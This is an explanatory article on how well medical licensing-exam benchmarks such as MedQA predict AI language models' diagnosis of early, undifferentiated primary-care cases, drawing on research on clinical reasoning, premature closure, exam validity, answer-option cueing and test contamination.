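# Medical exam benchmarks and AI diagnosis of early, undifferentiated cases

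## What is an undifferentiated early case, and what does an exam question leave out?

Medical exam benchmarks are sets of questions that researchers use to measure how much medicine an AI system knows. Most of the questions come from doctors' licensing exams or practice tests. The systems are mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The leading models now answer more than 95% of the questions correctly on MedQA, probably the best known of these benchmarks. But a patient who walks into a family doctor's office brings much less information than an exam question contains, and the evidence on how well the same models perform at that stage is mixed.

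The presenting complaint is the problem that brings a patient to the doctor, such as a cough, a headache or constant tiredness. From it the doctor builds a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings so far, ideally with how likely each one is. The doctor then adds or removes conditions based on questions, a physical examination and tests. Eventually the doctor chooses one condition as the working diagnosis and acts on it, while staying ready to abandon it. An undifferentiated case is one in which the patient's complaint could still have many causes and none has been established. Early cases are often undifferentiated, but not always, since a complaint such as a visibly bent forearm after a fall has few likely causes.

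### Why many visits end without a diagnosis

Visits to the doctor often end without a specific diagnosis. In a Danish survey from 2008 and 2009, 377 family doctors recorded the main problem of each patient they saw on one randomly assigned day, as they judged it at the end of the consultation. Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask (2016), in *Symptoms as the main problem*, analysed 2,286 of these patients, all adults who had come about a health problem. For 796 of them (34.8%), the doctor had recorded a symptom and no specific diagnosis. The doctors had not finished assessing some of these patients, and others may never have had a disease to find. The doctors expected 46.5% of the symptoms-only patients to turn out to have no disease.

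The figure was much lower in Finland. In *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024) found that 13.5% of the 503,001 diagnoses entered by family doctors in the city of Vantaa between 2016 and 2018 were symptom codes. Much of the gap seems to come from coding. For example, the Danish study counted back pain as a symptom, while the Finnish doctors used a classification that lists it as a diagnosis. Lehto and colleagues also think their figure is too low, because almost a tenth of visits had no code and some doctors may enter a disease code whenever the symptoms roughly fit one. Neither study separates first visits from later ones, and check-ups for known conditions lower both figures, so the share among first visits for a new complaint is probably higher.

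An early case is undifferentiated mainly because too little time has passed. Family doctors see illnesses at their onset, as Lehto and colleagues point out, and it can take a while before a disease shows itself or the problem goes away. Hospitals have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. In *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department*, 100 of 686 medical patients (14.6%) still had only an unspecific diagnosis when the emergency department admitted them to a ward, after any tests it had run.

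A visit can go well without ending in a diagnosis. The doctor may order a test, or may wait and use safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes should bring them back and when. Forcing a diagnosis can be worse, because it risks premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis or plan before gathering enough information.

### MedQA and the exams behind it

Licensing exams mostly test doctors with vignettes, which are short written cases in which someone has already chosen the facts. The National Board of Medical Examiners, whose staff work with the committees that write the US licensing exam, publishes a guide for question writers. Its template (NBME, 2021) starts with the patient's age and gender, followed by the place of care, the symptoms and how long they have lasted, history, physical findings and test results, in that order. A single question follows, such as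 which diagnosis is most likely, and then a list of options. In a question about diagnosis, the option that the answer key marks as correct is the reference diagnosis.

Only 16–20% of the questions on Step 2 CK, one of the exams in the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), test diagnosis, according to USMLE's *Step 2 CK Exam Content*. Others test the choice of laboratory studies, drug treatment, prognosis, prevention or professional conduct. None test taking a history or examining a patient, because Steps 1 and 3 cover those skills. Since May 2026, the exam has consisted of sixteen half-hour blocks of up to 20 questions, which allows about a minute and a half per question in a full block.

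MedQA turned material of this kind into a test for computers. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) collected questions from the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, using both real exam questions and mock tests that were free to read online. The English part, which is what people usually mean by MedQA, has 12,723 questions, and they randomly chose 1,273 of them as the test set. To stay within fair-use law, they also shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each English question, leaving four. Of 100 English questions they examined, 98 described a patient's case and the other two asked for a single fact.

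One of their sample questions shows how much information these cases include. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He had unprotected sex on a recent trip to Cancún, he has no sores or rash, his urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture grew nothing. The test-taker has to choose the most likely of four causes, and the answer is chlamydia. The vignette provides all the evidence for that answer, including the unprotected sex, which a real patient might well not have mentioned.

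The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the system picks the option marked correct. Random guessing scores about 25%. All wrong answers count equally, whether the missed disease is a cancer or a cold. A model gets no credit for ranking the right disease second or for expressing appropriate uncertainty.

In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7%. By 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5%. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) now report the highest scores on the full test set, from tests run in October 2026, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.86% correctly, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 96.78% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 95.13%, all on a low reasoning setting. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest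 public models of December 2026, but those models could hardly score much higher, since GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 questions.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) puts human experts at 87% on MedQA and the pass mark at 60%. In the paper's own runs, from September 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna shared the best score, 94.7%. Only 12 of the 1,273 questions were missed by all twelve of the main models tested. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 check the 107 questions that every model had missed across MedQA and three similar benchmarks, and it classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them.

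The testing company Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models, on the grounds that scores have saturated. The last table on its archived page, *MedQA* (2026), dates from April 2026 and uses a separate sample of 2,000 questions. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, ranks first with 96.52%, just ahead of GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a 2024 model can still lead the table, the benchmark no longer distinguishes strong models well.

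### One cough, two versions

In the clinic version of a case, a family doctor might know only that a 60-year-old has had four weeks of cough and tiredness. Both complaints are common. In the Vantaa records, cough was the second most common symptom code, with 6,119 entries, and the code for malaise and fatigue had 3,281. The long differential diagnosis includes the tail end of a viral infection, asthma, acid reflux, a side effect of some blood pressure drugs, heart failure, tuberculosis and lung cancer. The tiredness could also have a separate cause, such as anaemia or depression. Lung cancer is a cannot-miss diagnosis, meaning that it may be unlikely but does serious harm if overlooked.

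The exam version might read like this:

> A 60-year-old man comes to the office because of a 4-week history of cough and fatigue. He has smoked heavily for 40 years. He has lost weight without trying and has coughed up blood several times. His blood calcium is high. A chest X-ray shows a mass in the right lung. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
>
> A. Asthma
> B. Heart failure
> C. Lung cancer
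> D. Acid reflux
> E. Viral bronchitis

Many people with no medical training would get this right. The man and his cough are the same as before, but the question writer has already done much of the diagnostic work.

The writer of an exam question has already chosen the relevant facts. In the clinic, the smoking comes up if the doctor asks and the patient answers truthfully. Someone also has to think of weighing him and decide that a four-week cough warrants an X-ray. NBME tells writers to include all relevant facts and warns them against following real patients too closely, because real patients often have atypical features that confuse the candidate. Good vignettes also include irrelevant facts, and the candidate is tested partly on telling them from the relevant ones, but never has to notice that something is missing.

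These chosen details greatly affect how hard a case is. The document search that Jin and colleagues used in 2020 tended to find useful textbook passages when a few distinctive terms narrowed the diagnosis to one or two candidates, but it tended to fail when every symptom was common and could belong to many diseases. The two versions of the cough differ in much the same way. The search relied on keywords and was far cruder than a modern language model, so its results are weak evidence of what today's models can do.

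The exam version also has a guaranteed answer. Wrong options may be partly right, but experts must agree on the best one, or the item is flawed. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in their own benchmark assume the information supplied is enough to choose an answer, whereas a real patient's records and results may not be enough. After the first visit in the clinic version, "not known yet" may be the most accurate answer, but an exam question of this type doesn't offer that option.

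An exam question also includes the answer among its options, whereas a doctor in the clinic has to think of lung cancer unprompted. The options seem to matter a great deal, even though NBME wants questions that a good candidate could answer with them covered up. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from MedQA and two similar question sets, the average accuracy of the twelve models they tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least roughly 24 points. I would not attribute all of that drop to missing knowledge, because some questions make little sense without their options. One item, from a set based on Indian entrance exams, asks for "the true statement" about a type of baby tooth, which many different statements would satisfy.

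The exam question also leaves out time and cost. It supplies the blood test and X-ray results without anyone having to wait or pay for them. In the clinic, each test costs money, can turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests, and takes time in which the patient may get better or worse. That change can help with the diagnosis, since a cough that has gone after two more weeks suggests different causes from one that has not.

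Finally, the question writer has made serious disease likely. NBME advises writers to focus on problems that are common or potentially catastrophic, which is sensible for an exam that protects the public. As a result, the mix of diseases in exam questions may not match the mix in a waiting room. A condition's base rate is how common it is among patients like this one, before further findings are considered. The base rate of lung cancer among 60-year-olds with a four-week cough is far lower than its share of exam vignettes with a mass on the X-ray.

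These omissions are not the exam writers' fault, since they need one answer they can defend and the same conditions for every candidate, and the exam was never meant to be the only test a student passes before treating patients. But a model's score on the exam version of a case may not predict how it would do on the clinic version. There is reason to think it would, because the knowledge that links smoking, blood and high calcium to lung cancer also tells a doctor what to ask a tired man with a cough, and a model without it would fail on both versions. A model could have all of that knowledge, however, and still not ask, name cancer too readily, or settle on bronchitis. Models therefore need to be tested on both versions to find out whether success on the first predicts success on the second.

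## How do doctors reason at the start of a case, and how do they go wrong?

A doctor who hears that a 60-year-old has been coughing for four weeks thinks of a few possible diagnoses within seconds or minutes, and these guide the questions that follow. Psychologists and medical educators have studied this stage since the 1970s. They largely agree on what doctors do, but not on why it sometimes goes wrong. The disagreement matters for AI because one side blames gaps in knowledge, and language models can reproduce a great deal of medical knowledge.

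### The first few minutes

The founding work is *Medical Problem Solving*, a 1978 book by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes how researchers in the 1970s watched doctors and students interview people who played patients, and had the interviewers think aloud. The doctors formed one or a few hypotheses early, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. With the cough, a doctor might first think of a lingering viral infection and acid reflux, and so ask about fever and heartburn. If the answers fit, the doctor may stop asking questions. If they don't, or if the patient mentions losing weight, the doctor may think of lung cancer or tuberculosis and ask new questions.

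Most early studies of this kind used specialists, who might not think like other doctors. Barrows, Norman and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, therefore randomly picked 18 family doctors and 19 general internists and gave them simulated patients in an ordinary practice setting. In 62 encounters, these doctors also consistently formed several hypotheses early.

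In 1985, the evaluation researcher Christine McGuire objected to calling doctors' first ideas about a case hypotheses. She argued that a label that comes to mind within moments looks more like pattern-matching, according to *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*.

A doctor's first ideas about a case seem to affect its outcome. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* describes a study in which family doctors thought aloud after reading a short description of a patient. Those who did not mention cancer at that point were less likely to diagnose it at the end of the consultation or to refer the patient to a specialist. This is only a correlation, and the doctors who mentioned cancer may simply have known more about it.

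*Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a patient simulator, gives firmer evidence that an early idea changes what people ask. Participants who received a diagnosis beforehand asked fewer questions about the patient's history, whether that diagnosis was right or wrong. They rarely tested the diagnosis and often kept a wrong one to the end.

### Stored patterns of illness

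Researchers looked for a general reasoning skill that separates experts from beginners, hoping that medical schools could teach it, but they did not find one. Students, like experienced doctors, form early hypotheses and test them, and Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) concluded that this process stays much the same from entering medical school to practising as a doctor. Diagnoses did improve with education. The only process measure in the study that rose with both education and results was a score for the content of the hypotheses, meaning that the experts thought of better possible diagnoses.

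One explanation is that experts remember more patterns of illness. Schmidt and Mamede describe one kind of pattern, the illness script, which is a mental scenario of who gets a disease, what it does to the body and which symptoms and signs result. A script for heart failure might begin with an older person who has had a heart attack, continue with fluid collecting in the lungs, and end with breathlessness when lying flat and swollen ankles. When a patient shows some of these features, the doctor recalls the script and knows to check for the others. Other researchers think that doctors store typical examples of a disease or memories of individual patients. Schmidt and Mamede think several kinds of pattern probably coexist.

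Elstein's group found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, as we would expect if diagnosis depends on particular patterns. This is called case specificity, and later studies found it even within a single specialty. Correlations between scores on two cases have typically been only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A fair test of a doctor therefore needs many cases. If *r* is the average correlation between cases, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of a test with *n* cases as *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, takes 16 cases if *r* is 0.2 and 36 if it is 0.1.

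Many psychologists describe this in terms of fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking (Type 1 or System 1) works by association, takes little effort and is mostly unconscious. It would explain how a diagnosis pops into the doctor's head. Slow thinking (Type 2 or System 2) applies rules, takes effort and is under conscious control, as when the doctor asks whether reflux could also explain the tiredness. In the version that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized, errors start in fast thinking and slow thinking fails to correct them.

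### Settling too early

Given this account of early hypotheses, one would expect doctors to make the error called premature closure. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave three case abstracts to medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and physicians, and asked them to list each patient's problems completely and precisely. Premature closure was frequent, raters agreed well on where it occurred, and it seemed equally common at every level of training. Because the abstracts fixed the facts in advance, the participants erred by concluding too much from the information they had, not by asking too few questions.

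The same problem turned up in real records. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) audited 35 cases and judged that 24 had unjustified diagnostic conclusions of a kind typical of premature closure. Other doctors readily accepted these conclusions, which then influenced further tests and treatment.

Both studies inferred premature closure from what people wrote down. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) measured reading time to try to observe it as it happened. They gave 12 vignettes to 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Some versions contained a striking detail that suggested the wrong disease, such as past prostate cancer in a man with liver cirrhosis. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without such a detail,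 0.11 when it came at the start and 0.17 when it came at the end. The students also read faster when it came at the start, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49, which may have been because they had already decided on a diagnosis.

Faster reading cannot be the whole explanation, however. When the misleading detail came at the end, students had already read nearly everything else, yet they gave wrong answers that matched it almost as often (0.30) as when it came at the start (0.33). The instructions also encouraged haste by telling students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct. Accuracy on the undistorted cases was 0.27, so most of these students could not have made most of the diagnoses anyway.

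### What reviews of real errors found

The best-known evidence on premature closure in practice comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), in which Graber, Franklin and Gordon defined it as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. They analysed 100 errors involving internists, found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven of the 100 were nobody's fault, and the other 93 had 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Faults in the system, such as poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in thinking to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

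Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*, studied cases closer to undifferentiated ones. They searched the records of two US health systems for patients who went into hospital unexpectedly, or came back for more care, within 14 days of a primary care visit. Physicians reviewed samples of these visits and a control sample of other visits. A missed diagnosis counted as an error only if the information at the first visit pointed to it or should have prompted tests that would have revealed it. The reviewers confirmed 190 errors. Errors occurred in 20.9% of the reviewed visits that were followed by an unplanned hospital stay, and in 2.1% of the control visits.

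Few of the missed diseases were rare. The missed diagnoses covered 68 different conditions, most commonly pneumonia (6.7%) and worsening heart failure (5.7%), and the most common complaint was a cough. Something went wrong during the consultation in 78.9% of the cases. Reviewers found problems with the history in 56.3%, with the physical examination in 47.4% and with ordering further tests in 57.4%.

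In 81.1% of the cases, the doctor had recorded no differential diagnosis. However, Singh and colleagues give no matching figure for visits without errors, and a busy doctor may consider alternatives without writing them down. How the errors were discovered may be more informative. About half came to light because the original symptom had not gone away, and only about a fifth at a planned follow-up.

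Most of these errors came from visits that were followed by something bad, so the sample may be unusual. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* avoids that problem because its reviewers read randomly chosen consultations at 21 English general practices. Of 2,057 consultations, 89 (4.3%) contained at least a possible missed opportunity to make the diagnosis. Problems with the history, the examination or the ordering of tests contributed to 68% of those, close to the American figure.

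### A list of suggestions before the first question

If the first few ideas matter so much, adding to them should help. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues tested this on 297 family doctors in England in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014). Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. For each one, the doctor read a short introduction, asked a researcher for any other facts they wanted, and then gave a diagnosis.

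A control group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list was based only on the patient's background and complaint, had 17 entries on average, and always included the right diagnosis. A third group gave a diagnosis, then saw which conditions their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds of a correct diagnosis, relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
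|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | – |
| List before the first question | 69% | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
| List after a first diagnosis | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

The early list helped even though it contained only the names of diseases. The doctors who saw it did not ask detectably more questions or take longer. Presumably some of them knew enough to recognise the right disease but would not have thought of it in time without the list.

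There is less evidence that the timing was crucial. The paper compares each list with no list, and the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the late list may have been nearly as useful. The cases also favoured any list, because the correct diagnosis was always less common than the main alternative. In an ordinary clinic, where the more common disease is usually the correct diagnosis, the same lists might lead to needless tests and referrals.

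### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

The emergency physician Pat Croskerry is a leading advocate of the view that many diagnostic errors are caused by cognitive biases, which are habits of thought that lead to predictable mistakes. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, treat these biases as fundamental to understanding diagnosis and argue that clinicians have been reluctant to learn about them. One example in Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* is "playing the odds", which means choosing a harmless diagnosis in an ambiguous case because it is much more likely than a serious one. A doctor who did this with patients who have a cough would nearly always be right but would occasionally miss a cancer.

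The opposing view is that doctors go wrong mainly because they lack the relevant knowledge. Its leading advocate is Geoffrey Norman, who also worked on the early studies of hypotheses. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024), Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues argue that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, and that the cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge. In experiments, telling doctors to slow down and be thorough has mostly not improved their accuracy. Courses on recognising biases did not reduce diagnostic errors in the few cases where errors were measured afterwards. Having doctors recheck a case for findings that don't fit has worked somewhat better, though mainly when they knew enough to use what they found.

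*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to an earlier version of Norman's argument, points out that clinical reasoning is fast and rarely documented, so faults in it are hard to detect. This is a good reason not to conclude that biases are rare, but it also casts doubt on claims to have found them in patients' records. Reviewers have to reconstruct what the doctor was thinking, and they usually know how the case turned out. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that hindsight bias then makes the correct diagnosis look more obvious than it was at the time.

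Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured how much a case's outcome affects the biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians, all members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, to read eight cases and pick out the biases from a list. The outcome implied that the diagnosis had been correct in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was near chance, with scores between 0 and 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

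Norman co-wrote the paper. Its cases were deliberately ambiguous, so reviewers might agree better on obvious examples, and Voytovich's raters did agree well on a narrower question. The result still weakens the case that premature closure is the leading cause of error. Graber and colleagues started with cases they knew had gone wrong. Reviews of errors leave out the doctor who settles on reflux after two questions and is right, so they cannot show how often settling early does harm.

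Hindsight probably makes judgements about knowledge unreliable too. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, a review of malpractice claims by Gandhi, Kachalia and colleagues, lists inadequate knowledge as a factor in 86 of 181 errors (48%), whereas Graber's group had called it uncommon. The two groups studied different kinds of cases, but a gap that wide suggests that the results depend heavily on how reviewers assign causes.

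The experiments are better evidence, and they lean towards Norman's side but don't settle the matter. Al Essa and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments in which misleading details had no effect on physicians who knew which findings separate look-alike diseases. But Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) found that level of training was unrelated to accuracy on their diagnostic task, although senior doctors surely know more than students. Experience made no difference in Kostopoulou's trial either. Norman's side can reply that years in practice are a poor measure of knowledge, since doctors also forget.

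The two views also overlap. If a doctor knows about lung cancer but does not think of it, Croskerry could call that a bias and Norman could call it a failure to access knowledge. Premature closure is consistent with both views. Al Essa and colleagues regard it as a consequence of trusting a wrong first hypothesis, and a doctor could do that because of either a bias or a failure to access knowledge.

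### What each view predicts for a language model

The two explanations are hard to separate in doctors, because no doctor knows all of medicine. Gaps in knowledge are a less likely explanation for the mistakes of a model that answers more than 95% of MedQA questions correctly.

If biases are the main problem, wide knowledge should not be enough for a model to diagnose early cases well. The model could do well on complete vignettes but give too much weight to the first striking detail of an early case, then keep its first diagnosis as contrary facts arrive. This prediction depends on models having the same biases as doctors. Doctors take mental shortcuts partly because their time and attention are limited, and models have different limits. Models may still have learned similar habits from text that people wrote, so researchers need to test directly whether models settle on a diagnosis too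 early.

If gaps in knowledge are the main problem, a model with very wide knowledge should make few errors, and its performance should vary less from case to case than a doctor's. High exam scores would then suggest good performance on early cases. But exams may not test the knowledge that early cases require, such as how pneumonia looks on its first day or how often a cough clears up by itself. A model may also fail to use a fact it contains, which may partly explain the large drop in scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal saw when they removed the answer options from exam questions.

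The views are easiest to tell apart when a model diagnoses the full version of a case correctly but gets the early version wrong. Suppose it diagnoses the cough as bronchitis, but includes lung cancer when asked for ten possible causes. It could retrieve the relevant knowledge, so its error was settling on a diagnosis too soon. If lung cancer is missing even from the list, it is more likely that the model failed to access what it knew.

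Under either explanation, the model's first answer would not be an error merely because the patient turned out to have cancer. If nothing known at that point favoured cancer over bronchitis, the model should be judged on whether it kept cancer open as a possibility and asked about smoking, weight loss and coughing up blood. Those questions matter because medical knowledge can't supply facts about the patient that nobody asked for. Singh's reviewers found problems with the history in more than half of the doctors' errors.

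## Why does an exam score say less about a model than about a doctor?

Doctors who do well in exams tend to give better care for years afterwards, which is the best reason to take a model's exam score seriously. But all the evidence for this link comes from people. A model can earn the same score while lacking many of the abilities a doctor with that score would have.

### Scores do predict how doctors practise

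Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts later performance outside the test. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2002), in *Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care*, measured it by following 912 family doctors in Quebec through their first four to seven years of practice, during which they saw 3.4 million patients. Each additional standard deviation in licensing exam score (roughly the gap between an average candidate and one who beats 84% of the others) was associated with 17.4 more mammography screenings per 1,000 patients a year. Doctors who scored higher on drug knowledge also wrote fewer prescriptions that were unsafe for the patient, with a relative risk of 0.88 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.00).

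A 2021 study by the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies US internists, comes closer to early diagnosis. The board's *Strong Link Between Diagnostic Knowledge and Avoiding Death* describes how its researchers compared more than 1,400 exam results with outcomes for 42,407 Medicare patients. Each patient had a new complaint that could point to one of 13 conditions doctors often miss, such as stroke, pneumonia or a clot in the lung. For every 1,000 visits, patients of doctors in the top third on diagnostic questions had 2.9 fewer deaths than patients of doctors in the bottom third. They also had 4.1 fewer hospital stays and 4.9 fewer emergency visits for the 13 conditions within 90 days.

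Better diagnosis probably can't explain the whole gap in deaths. In a summary of research on similar doctors, Gray, Vandergrift and Lipner put overall mortality at 0.8% within 90 days, or 8 deaths per 1,000, so a difference of 2.9 per 1,000 would be more than a third of all deaths. The researchers adjusted for patients' other illnesses and the type of practice, but high-scoring doctors may still have had healthier patients or better-run clinics.

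Comparing doctors within the same hospital removes some of these differences. ABIM's *Higher scores on the LKA associated with reduced post hospitalization death* reports a 2025 comparison covering more than 260,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on a knowledge test were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. A critique, Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, objects that the stays took place two years before the doctors took the test, so the scores did not strictly predict the deaths. It also reports that, compared with the bottom quarter, the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays and the middle two quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer. The test apparently identified the weakest doctors but did not distinguish among the rest.

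The internists that Gray and colleagues describe answered 75.0% of diagnostic questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which left room for strong and weak doctors to score differently. The best models score within about two points of each other on MedQA, close to the maximum, so even if the evidence about doctors applied to models, it would be of limited use for comparing the leading ones.

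### What a doctor's licence adds to the score

Fully licensed doctors have passed a written exam and spent years questioning and examining patients under supervision. The exam can leave out much of what they have learned because their training covers it. A model that learned from text can pass the exam without that training. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compare licensing exams to the SAT, which serves as a proxy for a student's chances of success at college. They see no compelling reason to assume that licensing exams serve the same purpose for language models.

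Canadian data suggest that the link between medical knowledge and clinical skill is fairly weak in people. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covers 3,424 doctors who took both a written exam and an exam with actors playing patients. Their multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.21 with their scores for taking a history and examining the patient. Some of that weakness is measurement noise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which gives 0.21 / √(0.91 × 0.66), or about 0.27.

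A doctor's multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well they take a history compared with other doctors. We can expect a high scorer to take an adequate history mainly because they are a doctor, and over 93% of this group passed the exam with actors playing patients on their first attempt. A model's high score doesn't give us this reason to expect an adequate history.

Some abilities go together in models too. For example, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that each developer's larger model beat its smaller one on average, both with and without answer options. However, a model's exam score may be a poor guide to its other abilities. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for free-text advice on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, and scored the advice against points from verified doctors' replies. GPT-5.1 scored 38.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 18.3%. But GPT 5.1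 and the slightly newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same score on the last MedQA table from Vals AI.

These percentages are rough. The grader, GPT-4.1, might favour other OpenAI models, and its scores correlated only 0.54 with physicians' scores. Advice can also be good without matching what another doctor wrote. The errors are still informative. GPT-4.1 also classified the causes of each leading model's 100 worst answers. It attributed 35–48% of the failures to not tailoring the advice to the patient, and rarely attributed them to missing knowledge. Giving GPT-5.2, the top scorer, access to medical references raised its score on new cases only from 36.8% to 37.2%, which also suggests that a lack of facts was not its main problem.

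### Help from the answer options

Cueing occurs when the answer options steer a test-taker towards the right answer or a plausible wrong one. On balance, options help people, and they help weaker candidates most.

Models show a similar pattern. In the September 2026 runs, where scores fell by an average of 31 points without answer options, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that larger models outscored smaller ones from the same family by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without. Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, the two models specialised for medicine, lost the most when the options were removed (40.0 and 37.6 points). Their medical training may have trained them to rely on the options.

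The order of the options can matter too. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the same two MedGemma models on questions from Indian entrance exams. Shuffling the options changed the chosen answer 59.1% of the time and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 points. A model that had worked out the answer should pick it wherever it appears. I would not generalise from these numbers, though, because both models date from May 2025 and something in the set-up may have made the larger one unusually weak. It scored 64.5% with the paper's best method, while Nananukul and Kejriwal got 79.7% from it on a sample of questions from the same source.

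A doctor's differential diagnosis is a ranked list, so it matters whether models can produce one. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a large change in performance when models had to give a ranked list instead of choosing an option, and suggests that ranked lists are less familiar to them. The models included HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, which their developers had trained specifically on multiple-choice questions, so stronger general models may perform better.

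An exam question differs from an early case even without answer options. Schuwirth and Van Der Vleuten (2004), in *Different written assessment methods*, argue that the skill a question tests depends more on what it asks than on how the candidate records the answer. If we delete the five options from the lung cancer vignette, the candidate has to recall the diagnosis but is still given the smoking history and the X-ray.

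### Questions a model may have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. MedQA has been online since 2020, so some contamination is likely. A model could then score well by remembering answers, and the score would be weak evidence of how well it would diagnose new patients.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had seen the exam questions before by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%. Some of these may be good guesses, since a list of four sexually transmitted infections gives a strong hint about the patient. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Even if memory caused that whole gap, it would add only about two points to the total score when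 a model knew a quarter of the questions (0.25 × 7.4). The true effect could be larger, because a model may have seen a question and still fail to reconstruct it.

Tests with newer material also suggest a small effect:

- In the *LiveMedBench* study, 32 of the 38 models did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended than on the full set, but the largest drop was 4 points. Medical advice also changes over time, so memory may not explain even that.
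- *MedAgent-R1* (2026) presents a medical model that answered 73.0% of 100 newly written questions correctly, against an average of 75.1% on standard benchmarks. The paper treats this as ruling out inflation from memorised answers. With only 100 questions, however, the margin of error is about nine points either way.
- *PersianMedQA* (2025) uses Iranian residency exams from 2011 to 2024. Accuracy held steady on the last two years of questions, which were too recent to be in most of the models' training data.

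Contamination therefore probably adds a few points to the leading models' scores, much less than having answer options to choose from does. Neither effect is large enough to produce a score above 95% without medical knowledge.

### What happened when educators tested reasoning directly

Medical educators had doubts about multiple-choice exams long before language models existed. In the 1970s, many used patient management problems, long paper simulations of a case. The candidate chose questions, examinations and tests from long lists and uncovered each result. This was much more like practice, but the scoring rewarded thoroughness, so a student who ordered nearly everything could outscore an expert who reached the diagnosis in a few well-chosen steps.

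Results also varied greatly from one case to the next, a problem known as case specificity, and an exam had time for only a few long cases. By the mid-1980s educators were turning to short cases, as the assumptions about problem-solving behind the long simulations lost support, according to *How to write short cases for assessing problem solving skills*.

One result was the key-feature question, which asks only about the decisions in a case that are likely to harm the patient if the candidate gets them wrong. For the man with a four-week cough, it might ask which test to order now and which diagnoses to rule out first. Candidates write their answers or pick them from a list, and can lose marks for harmful choices as well as omissions. Canada added such questions to its licensing exam in 1992.

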